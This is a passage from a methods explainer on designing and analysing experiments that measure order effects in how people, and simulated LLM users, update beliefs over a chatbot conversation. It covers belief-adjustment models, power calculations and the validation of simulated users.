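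The participant sends a prewritten message before each reply, and the two always stay together. The extension block begins with a remark that many people in town cycle to work, and the caution block begins with a question about what could go wrong. Later messages in the extension block agree with the previous suggestion so that each reply can build on it. The researcher has decided in advance that the material should count as simple, so every reply is two short sentences long.

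Two small groups test the script first. One group rates how strongly each reply supports or undermines the claim, and the researcher adjusts the wording until the two blocks are about equally strong. The other group reads both complete versions and rates how natural they sound. If one version sounds less natural, the researcher rewrites the transitions between the blocks.

The main experiment then runs as follows:

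1. A computer assigns each participant at random to one of the four combinations of order and response mode.
2. Everyone reads a short description of the plan and rates the chance of a first-year profit from 0 to 100.
3. Everyone goes through the six pairs of messages. After each of the first five replies, the step-by-step participants rate the chance of a profit again, while the others rate how easy the reply was to read.
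4. After the sixth reply, everyone rates the chance of a profit. This rating is the outcome.
5. Everyone rates how much they trust the chatbot and how much sense the conversation made.

The readability question gives both response modes the same pauses without requiring a judgement from the end-of-sequence participants. The trust ratings help separate contrast from a change in trust.

Suppose people start at 50, each reply has a strength of 0.2, and α and β, the sensitivities to negative and positive evidence, are both 0.6. Suppose also that people who judge only at the end give 60% of the weight to the first block. The belief-adjustment model then predicts these final ratings:

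| Response mode | Extensions first | Cautions first | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 45 | 55 | Recency of 10 points |
| End-of-sequence | 51 | 49 | Primacy of 2 points |

A primacy effect of 2 points would take a very large sample to detect. It is more useful to test whether the 10-point recency effect shrinks or disappears when people judge only at the end. If the effect remains at full size, the participants were probably revising their opinions as they read. The model predicts this only for complex material, so the result would count against the model with these short replies.

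The researcher could then give the same six points to a live chatbot, with the two blocks in random order. If the effect appears with the script but not in the live chat, something in the live exchange probably counteracts it. The researcher could first check how the chatbot worded the later points and what arguments users typed themselves.

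## How is a sequence effect measured and separated from other drift?

In the repair-van experiment, the order effect comes from one subtraction:

order effect = average final rating with cautions first − average final rating with extensions first

A positive result means recency, because ratings were higher when the encouragement came last, and a negative result means primacy. Random assignment should make the two groups equally optimistic on average before they start. If both groups start at 50, and the group that received the encouragement last ends at 62 while the other ends at 56, the average drift is 9 points and the order effect is 6.

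If a live chatbot sometimes departs from the assigned schedule, comparing people by their assigned schedule makes the order effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the true effect is 10 points. The chatbot always puts the extensions first when it should, but puts the cautions first in only 80% of the conversations assigned to that order. The groups will then differ by 8 points. Dividing 8 by 0.8 gives back the 10 points, but only if the schedule affected people solely through the order of the extensions and cautions. If the chatbot also words its cautions more gently when it opens with them, the division gives the wrong answer.

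### How much each position counts

To find out which turns within the blocks mattered most, the researcher needs many different orders and a measure of how strong each reply is. A separate group can provide this measure by reading each reply on its own and rating it from −1 (strongly against the claim) to +1 (strongly for it). The main participants then read the replies in random permissible orders, and the researcher fits this equation:

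final belief = a + b × starting belief + w_1 × s_1 + … + w_6 × s_6

Here s_1 is the strength of whichever reply came first, w_1 is the weight of the first position, and so on. Weights that fall from w_1 to w_6 indicate primacy, and weights that rise indicate recency. If the first and last weights are both high, early and late replies count for more than the middle ones.

If everyone reads the same six replies, the replies' strengths add up to the same total in every order. The researcher can tell that the last position counts for more than the first, but not how much either counts by itself. To estimate each position's weight, the researcher has to give some people different replies.

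Six weights take a lot of data to estimate. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a single memory parameter instead. People and language models played a game with four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, they guessed which button was the biased one. The researchers calculated how much each press should have changed a Bayesian's belief and weighted these changes by position. If we call the memory parameter λ, the weights are:

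- when λ is above 0, e^(−λ × number of later turns), which is recency
- when λ is 0, the same for every turn
- when λ is below 0, e^(λ × number of earlier turns), which is primacy

With six turns and a λ of 0.2, the first turn has 37% of the weight of the last. This method forces the weights to rise or fall steadily, so someone who remembers the beginning and end of a chat but forgets the middle could get a λ near zero.

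Both methods assume that a reply's influence depends only on its position. Under the contrast rule, it also depends on the replies that follow, because a caution removes part of the belief that earlier encouragement produced. The rule therefore predicts that later replies will have more weight when some replies encourage and others caution, but that all replies will have equal weight when they are all encouraging. If later replies have more weight in both cases, people may be averaging the replies or forgetting the early ones.

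### Fitting α and β

The step-by-step ratings also allow a direct test of the belief-adjustment model. For one positive and one negative item, the model predicts a gap of αβpn between the two orders. The same formula works for whole blocks if βp becomes P, the share of doubt that the extensions remove, and αn becomes N, the share of belief that the cautions remove. With three equally strong replies in each block:

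P = 1 − (1 − βp)³

N = 1 − (1 − αn)³

predicted gap = P × N

The researcher can estimate P and N from the first block alone. Suppose the average rises from 50 to 66 among people who read the extensions first, and falls from 50 to 34 among people who read the cautions first. P and N are then both 0.32. Since the separate group rated the replies at a strength of 0.2, α and β are both about 0.6. The predicted gap is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10 points.

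Bayes' rule predicts no gap from the same numbers. Going from 50% to 66% multiplies the odds by 1.94, and going from 50% to 34% divides them by 1.94, so a Bayesian would end at 50% in either order. The second-block ratings then show whether the gap is closer to 10 points or to zero. This is a fair test because neither prediction used those ratings. If the researcher had fitted α and β to all the ratings, the model would match the observed gap partly because the gap had helped to set α and β.

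Group averages can still mislead. Suppose half the participants respond strongly to extensions and ignore cautions, with a P of 0.64 and an N of 0, and the other half do the reverse. Both averages are again 0.32, which predicts a 10-point gap, but no participant shows an order effect. Each step-by-step participant rates both blocks, so the researcher can check whether those who respond most to extensions respond least to cautions.

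### Noise and changes of model

Researchers have to run each order several times to measure a language model's chance variation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) used this control to test whether models become more confident as they elaborate on their own answers. Three models answered questions in three ways: a single time with no follow-up, in a conversation with four follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", and five times in separate sessions. The main comparison used 15 questions per model.

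| Model | Change in confidence over one conversation | Change over five separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 points | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise. Claude was the only model whose conversations differed reliably from its separate sessions, and its confidence fell. Almost all of the fall came from five open-ended questions, on which confidence dropped by an average of 9.4 points. One follow-up in every conversation asked what the model was most and least confident about, and that question might have made it more hesitant.

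Harshavardhan also concludes that conversation prevents a natural improvement in calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy). Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 in the first separate session to 0.005 in the second, but stayed high in conversation. However, a model in a fresh session has no access to the previous one, so practice can't explain the drop, and a problem with the scoring seems more likely.

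Chance variation also matters when people read transcripts that a live model helped write. If 200 people read one transcript of each order, a difference in results between the orders could come from one well-chosen phrase in a transcript rather than the order itself. Using several transcripts per order reduces this risk.

The researcher should also use the same model throughout. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early replies and another write the last. On a three-turn test of instruction following, the switch changed success rates by −8 to +13 percentage points, compared with conversations in which the second model wrote every reply. Chat services sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, for example during an upgrade, so the researcher should record which model wrote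 each reply.

Khraishi and colleagues compared the two versions of each conversation, so differences in difficulty between conversations cancelled out. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole conversations. An order experiment on a model can do the same with two orders of each script. In their biology test, Igoe and colleagues similarly subtracted each problem's average over the four positions, so that problems with unusually compelling evidence didn't distort the comparison.

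### Length and unrelated chat

The number of turns can't explain a difference between two orders of the same six replies, but it may explain some of the remaining drift. To measure its effect, the researcher can lengthen a conversation without adding arguments. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used this control with GPT-5.1 on 200 school maths problems. During each conversation, a simulated user added details, corrected them or switched to a different task.

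| Conversation | Turns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem at once | 1 | 98.0% |
| Three changes | 4 | 87.0% |
| Three changes and three repeated turns | 7 | 87.5% |
| Six changes | 7 | 82.0% |

Accuracy fell with more changes but did not visibly fall when turns were repeated. Tack and colleagues conclude that the changes matter more than the length. The evidence is modest, because the two seven-turn versions differ by only 11 answers out of 200. Because the experiment measured accuracy, it also doesn't show whether length affects beliefs.

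An unrelated exchange, such as one about how to remove oil from a shirt, is a safer way to lengthen the repair-van chat than repeated turns or a neutral remark about the business. People might count a repeated argument twice, and a neutral remark would move someone who averages the replies towards the middle of the scale. The unrelated exchange should go in the same place in both orders, so that the delay before the final rating stays the same.

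A comparison group that discusses only an unrelated topic shows how much ratings drift without relevant arguments. In PersuasionTrace, for example, Moore and colleagues had a comparison group rate one claim while discussing another topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Any change in such a group's ratings may come from the passage of time or the repeated questions.

### The effect of asking

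According to the belief-adjustment model, asking for a rating after every turn can create a recency effect. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change people's behaviour and may encourage them to keep their answers stable. Someone who has just typed 70 may not want to look fickle by typing 45. This reluctance would make the order effect smaller, so researchers can't assume that repeated ratings always exaggerate it.

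The repair-van experiment also randomises the response mode, so it can measure the effect of asking. This is the order effect in the step-by-step group minus the order effect in the end-of-sequence group, which the model predicts will be 10 − (−2) = 12 points.

To learn when beliefs change in people who aren't asked every turn, the researcher could add a third group in which each person gives one extra rating after a randomly chosen turn. The averages for each turn would form a belief trajectory, even though nobody gave more than one rating during the chat. But if the extra rating could follow any of the first five replies, each point on the trajectory would come from only a fifth of the group.

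### Testing for rational updating without a known answer

Nobody knows the true chance that the mechanic's van will make money, so a researcher can't mark people's ratings as right or wrong. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't need the right answer. It uses two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in belief

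uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

For a Bayesian, the average movement in belief equals the average fall in uncertainty. Suppose you win a prize if two fair coins both land heads, so your belief that you'll win starts at 0.25. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and your belief drops to 0, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875. Your uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and ends at 0, so it falls by the same amount.

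The reason is clearest for a single step:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2 × old belief − 1) × (old belief − new belief)

A Bayesian can't expect her next belief to be higher or lower than her current one, because if she did, she would already have changed her mind. The last bracket therefore averages zero, and so does the whole expression. A reliably positive average means people's beliefs move too much for what they learn, and a reliably negative one means they move too little. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than Bayes' rule implies. They recommend using the test only when the squared changes in the whole dataset add up to at least 3. In the repair-van experiment, someone who followed the contrast rule would add about 0.023 to that total, so the test would need about 130 people.

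The test can detect some errors that produce order effects. People who discount their old beliefs show recency and usually move too much, while people who overweight them favour early evidence and usually move too little. But the test doesn't compare different orders, so its result can't establish an order effect. For example, someone who squares every likelihood ratio moves too much without showing an order effect. The test can also miss a real order effect, because the two tendencies Benjamin describes, underweighting new evidence and underweighting existing beliefs, push its result in opposite directions and could cancel out.

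The repair-van experiment has three features that make the test a poor fit:

- People start near 50%, where the first bracket in the formula is zero, so the test can't detect any error in how they respond to the first reply.
- Random variation in ratings looks like excess movement. If each rating varies by about 5 points for no reason, this adds about 0.005 per step, more than the average squared change of 0.004 that the contrast rule predicts.
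- The script always contains three extensions and three cautions. A Bayesian who doesn't know this could rise from 50% to 66% and return to 50%. Her belief has moved and her uncertainty hasn't fallen, so she would seem irrational.

The last problem arises because the test assumes that people understand how their evidence is produced. The test is better suited to live conversations about many different questions, as long as people know how much the chatbot flatters them.

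*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to five language models. The models chose which experiments to run next, and another model estimated their beliefs from their written reasoning. Noise in these estimates would make even a rational agent seem to overreact, so the researchers corrected for it. They found that all five models still overreacted to new data.

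Akke and colleagues also used a related measure from *Martingale Score* (2025) to test whether a belief predicts the direction of its next change. If high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the model is becoming entrenched. Noise affects this measure too, because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one.

### How many people the experiment needs

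Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed for each order is:

people per order = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the order effect divided by the standard deviation of the final ratings. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 393 people per order. Comparing the order effects in two response modes requires more people because it involves four averages instead of two, and each adds noise. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 785 people in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in all.

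The next table assumes that final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Result to detect | Size in points | People per group | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency in step-by-step judgement | 10 | 99 | 2 |
| A smaller order effect | 5 | 393 | 2 |
| Primacy in end-of-sequence judgement | 2 | 2,453 | 2 |
| Recency of 10 becomes primacy of 2 | 12 | 137 | 4 |
| Recency of 10 shrinks to 5 | 5 | 785 | 4 |

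The last two rows show why a researcher shouldn't plan only for the result the model predicts. An experiment with 137 people per group could detect a complete reversal but would probably miss the effect shrinking by half.

Adjusting for people's starting ratings reduces the number of participants needed. If starting and final ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance in final ratings, so 252 people per order are enough instead of 393. If the chatbot sometimes fails to follow its schedule and only 80% of the order effect remains, the number needed without the adjustment rises from 393 to 614 per order.

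A study that finds no order effect may have missed a small one. With 393 people per order and no adjustment, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Even if the two groups ended with identical averages, a real order effect of 3 points would be plausible.

### Second conversations and multiple tests

Having each person take part in both orders would reduce the number of people needed. If the two final ratings have a correlation of 0.3 across people, about 275 people could replace the two groups of 393. But someone who has read the mechanic's chat in one order would already know its content when reading it in the other. The second conversation should therefore be about a different plan, such as opening a bakery, and the researcher should randomise which plan comes first and which order it is presented in.

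Even then, the first conversation may affect the second. Someone whose first chat ended with three cautions may be wary of the encouragement that opens the next one. The researcher can look for this carry-over by analysing the first conversations separately, but this check uses only half the ratings and will miss small effects. Tests on language models avoid the problem if every conversation starts in a new session with any memory feature switched off.

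The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. On the instruction test, Khraishi and colleagues compared 72 pairs of different models and found 18 significant effects. About four would appear by chance if switching models had no effect, so most of the 18 are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones. Harshavardhan compared conversations with separate sessions for three models, and the result for Claude had a p-value of 0.036. A standard correction for three comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.017, so that result wouldn't pass.

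The best protection is to preregister the experiment by publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should name one main comparison, such as the order effect in the step-by-step group, and treat the position weights and other analyses as secondary. It should also record the choices about complexity and encoding that the belief-adjustment model's predictions depend on.

The plan should also state the rules for excluding participants. Biswas and colleagues asked people how their estimate of an AI system's accuracy would change after one correct or one incorrect answer, and some people's replies were inconsistent. The researchers had preregistered a strict, a lenient and a mixed rule for handling these, so they could check whether the choice of rule affected their conclusions. For the repair van, the plan should also give the smallest order effect that would matter in practice. If that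 is 3 points, the researcher can rule out an effect that matters only if the whole margin of error around the estimate lies between −3 and +3.

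## Can simulated users replace people in these tests?

If each extension builds on the previous extension and each caution on the previous caution, three of each can be arranged in 20 orders. At 393 people per order, testing them all would require 7,860 people for one business plan and 78,600 for ten. Moore and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each text conversation in PersuasionTrace. At that rate, ten plans would cost almost $200,000 in payments alone.

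A simulated user could go through all 20 orders in an afternoon. It would start each conversation with the same belief and no memory of the last one, which no person could do. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating chatbots. Simulated users have to meet a higher standard in order experiments, because these experiments measure the user's own belief.

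### A simulated user with explicit beliefs

The simplest simulated user is a language model prompted to reply as the user and report its agreement with a claim. Moore and colleagues compared this with a simulated user built around a Bayesian network. In such a network, each statement has a probability, and links between statements determine how belief in one affects belief in another. For the claim "Social media are making people stupid", the linked statements include one about feeds shortening attention spans and another about digital literacy courses reducing the harm.

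Whenever the persuader sends a message, the program takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. It scores each one for direction, style (logic, emotion or authority) and relevance to the linked beliefs.
2. A formula updates the beliefs. Each claim has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends on those scores and on how susceptible this user is to that style. A supporting claim multiplies the odds of a belief by 1 plus the strength, and an opposing claim divides them by the same amount. The links then pass the change on to the main claim.
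3. A language model writes the reply, using the new beliefs, the extracted claims and the conversation so far.

The researchers also tested a prompted model that could see the linked beliefs but had no formula for updating them.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Prompted model | Prompted model with linked beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
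| Replay error | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Extra movement from bare repetition | −6.9 points | +7.6 | +9.8 | – |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 7.7 points | 15.4 | 23.6 | – |
| Rank of bare repetition among six persuaders | 6th | 2nd | 1st | – |

The high human-likeness scores came from a language model, GPT-5.4, which read the conversations along with the belief ratings. A smaller model from the same family wrote the simulated replies. GPT-5.4 rated the network user about as plausible as a person, but that doesn't mean the user's beliefs changed by the right amount.

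Replay error is a more direct test. The researchers gave each simulated user the starting beliefs of a real person who had discussed social media, then compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The three simulated users' errors differed by only a quarter of a percentage point, and Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal. All three had slightly lower errors than the human comparison, but that doesn't show that they respond realistically, because a guess near the average is usually closer to a random person's result than another random person's would be.

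The repetition test showed a clearer difference between the simulated users. In this test, one persuader wrote only that the claim was true, or that it was false, in every message. This changed the prompted models' beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the arguments moved the belief by less than 1 point, while repetition moved it by 89. The network user responded less to repetition than to arguments.

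The choice of simulated user also changed which persuader seemed best. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading language models and the repeating persuader. The repeating persuader came first or second when prompted models simulated the user, and last when the network did. Nobody ran the same comparison with people, but bare repetition would probably not persuade them better than most of the leading models.

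A simulated user that responds to arguments on only one side of a claim can't show the order effect that the belief-adjustment model predicts, even if people would. For example, one prompted model moved 92 points when the persuader argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but didn't move at all when the persuader argued the opposite.

### Two ways to get order wrong

A prompted model is itself sensitive to the order of evidence. In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, putting a supportive result first instead of later multiplied the most order-sensitive model's odds by about 1.26. Suppose a simulated mechanic gives the same advantage to whichever block of replies comes first, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. If she starts at 50% and the blocks are equally strong, she ends at 56% with the extensions first and 44% with the cautions first. This is a 12-point primacy effect,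 whereas the belief-adjustment model predicted recency for people who judge step by step. If that prediction is right, a researcher who trusted the simulation would put a warning at the start of the chat when it would have more effect at the end.

Language models have shown the opposite order effect from people in a courtroom task. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had six models play the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey in London. The models received the same evidence in three instalments, with the items that most favoured conviction either first or last. They convicted more often when those items came first, even when prompted to follow Bayes' rule. Qiao and Lagnado's jurors, who responded step by step, showed recency, giving more weight to later evidence.

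The two experiments don't match closely, because Cheng and colleagues sorted individual items by how much they favoured conviction instead of presenting one side's case and then the other's. Some of their most striking figures also aren't evidence of an order effect. After the first instalment, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of trials in one order and 22% in the other, but the two courts had seen different evidence by then.

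The network user has the opposite problem, because its formula rules out order effects in scripted conversations, however many are run. The formula multiplies odds, so order makes no difference, as under Bayes' rule. If each extension multiplies the odds by 1.4 and each caution divides them by 1.4, a belief that starts at 50% ends at 50% in all 20 orders. The links don't change this, because each claim multiplies the probability of every combination of beliefs by a fixed weight.

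Order can still affect the network user through the language models before and after the formula. The model that splits messages also takes earlier turns as input, so it may score the same caution differently after three extensions. In a live chat, an early caution could also make the simulated mechanic sound worried, which might make the chatbot's extensions milder. Her final belief would then be lower than if the caution came last. This would look like primacy, but it would be due entirely to the weaker extensions.

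Replacing the formula with the contrast rule would make the simulated user show recency. Cheng and colleagues similarly wrote other updating rules into their prompts. Large models roughly followed the rules, while small ones often didn't. But an order effect that a researcher has built into a simulation is not evidence that people have it.

### Keeping the same person in both orders

Even if every simulated mechanic starts with the same description, comparing the two orders may mean comparing different people. A language model fills in whatever its prompt leaves out, so it may continue as a mechanic with no savings if the loan comes up first, or as one who is good at business if the office contracts come up first. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found changes like this when simulated users asked a chatbot about a book or film. Whether the chatbot praised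 or criticised the title affected what many of the simulated users later said about themselves, including traits the chat shouldn't have changed, such as their politics.

Researchers can easily adapt their check by asking each simulated mechanic, after the conversation, how much she had saved before it began. If 60% of the mechanics report savings in one order and 40% in the other, the groups are no longer comparable. Some difference will arise by chance, so researchers should also compare repeated runs of a single order. Lin and colleagues often reduced the problem by adding topic-relevant details to the user's description, but general details such as income and education sometimes made it worse. For the repair van, the description should specify the mechanic's savings and her attitude to risk.

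A simulated user in a live chat also has to respond as a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had language models write the user's next message in real conversations where a chatbot had challenged or endorsed the user's position. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulated user pushed back after 27.1% of each.

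That simulated user responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back against 16% of endorsements when a language model had judged the endorsed position correct, and 58% when the model had judged the position incorrect. It often disputed the opinion of the person it was playing. A simulated mechanic like this might reject an overoptimistic extension that a real mechanic would welcome, so the simulation would show too little drift.

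Two Claude-based simulated users distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did, but pushed back far more often overall. By contrast, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people, found that the simulators were too cooperative. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to all simulated users.

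### Using a simulated user to test a chatbot

Simulated users are easier to justify when the question is how the chatbot behaves. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had one language model play users who pressed an assistant towards a particular value over ten turns. One set of five scenarios pitted independence against security, and another pitted concern for others against personal power. The researchers also steered the assistant towards one of the two values, either through its instructions or by altering its internal activity. After each reply, they used the assistant's internal activity to measure which value it favoured.

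The study covered three assistants and four methods of steering, with every combination run five times, for a total of 2,850 conversations. When the user and the steering pushed for opposing values, the value the assistant had favoured from the start won in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made little difference whether the user or the steering was pushing for it.

Success in the first reply often did not last. In one condition, steering made Qwen3-14B strongly favour independence in its first reply, with a score of 2.10. By the second turn, the score had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.4, where it stayed, so a test of only the first reply would have missed the drop.

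Liscio and colleagues didn't vary the order of the user's arguments, so this fading isn't an order effect. Their set-up could test for one by having the simulated user argue for security for five turns and then for independence in some conversations, and the reverse in others, using the same scripted messages. The result would apply only to the assistant. Liscio and colleagues used a single user model and warn that their results aren't evidence of how real users would be affected.

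### A validation rule

Sounding human is weak evidence that a simulated user can predict an order effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. Three inexpensive older models predicted individual answers nearly as well as standard regression did. But the models' estimates of how much the experiment's messages changed people's answers were off by about 9 points on average, twice the error of regression.

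An order effect is also a difference between two groups, and in people it is usually about the size of that error. Li and Ji found smaller errors for beliefs than for actions, but across countries they found almost no correlation (0.10) between how realistic the simulated answers were and how accurate the estimated effects were. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

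A simulated user should therefore reproduce known human order effects before anyone trusts its predictions about new material. Qiao and Lagnado's courtroom experiment is a good place to start because it has two results to match: 19 points of recency in step-by-step judgement, and no reliable order effect when jurors judged each side's evidence as a whole. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose the model, the prompt and the user's description in advance. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites evidence that small changes in a prompt's format can dramatically alter simulated answers, so a researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt could eventually match almost any result.
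2. Run the original case in both orders and both response modes.
3. Run a case in which people showed no significant order effect, such as the auditors' all-positive evidence. This catches a simulated user that always favours the last item.
4. Repeat the test with a new human experiment that the model can't have read about in training.

The last step matters because a model may have memorised a published result, such as that of the well-known 1997 Gallup poll described in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026). Half the respondents judged Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's, and the other half did the reverse. The poll tested the order of questions, not the order of evidence.

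Passing the courtroom test would still be fairly weak evidence. If the jurors' ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error around the 19-point effect was about 11 points either way. Simulated effects of 9 and 29 points would both fall within that margin. Running 10,000 simulated jurors would estimate the simulator's effect precisely, but it wouldn't make the human result any more certain.

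### Preparing a human trial

Simulated users can be useful before they pass such a test, as long as the final result comes from people. Researchers can use them to check whether a live chatbot keeps to its schedule and whether it softens a caution after an enthusiastic message. They can also test their analysis on a simulated user that follows the contrast rule. If they build in a 10-point order effect and the analysis finds 4 points, the analysis has a fault.

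Language models can also screen scripts by reading them and predicting how much they will change people's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 1,035 people's conversations with a chatbot about everyday problems. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, and even the best model was off by about 14 points on average. Such predictions are too rough to estimate an order effect, but they might identify a block of replies that hardly changes anyone's mind.

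Finally, simulated users can help researchers choose which orders to test on people. A researcher could run all 20 orders with several simulators, select the two with the largest predicted difference, and add two more at random in case the simulators missed the orders that affect people most. At 393 people per order, the human trial would then need 1,572 people instead of 7,860.
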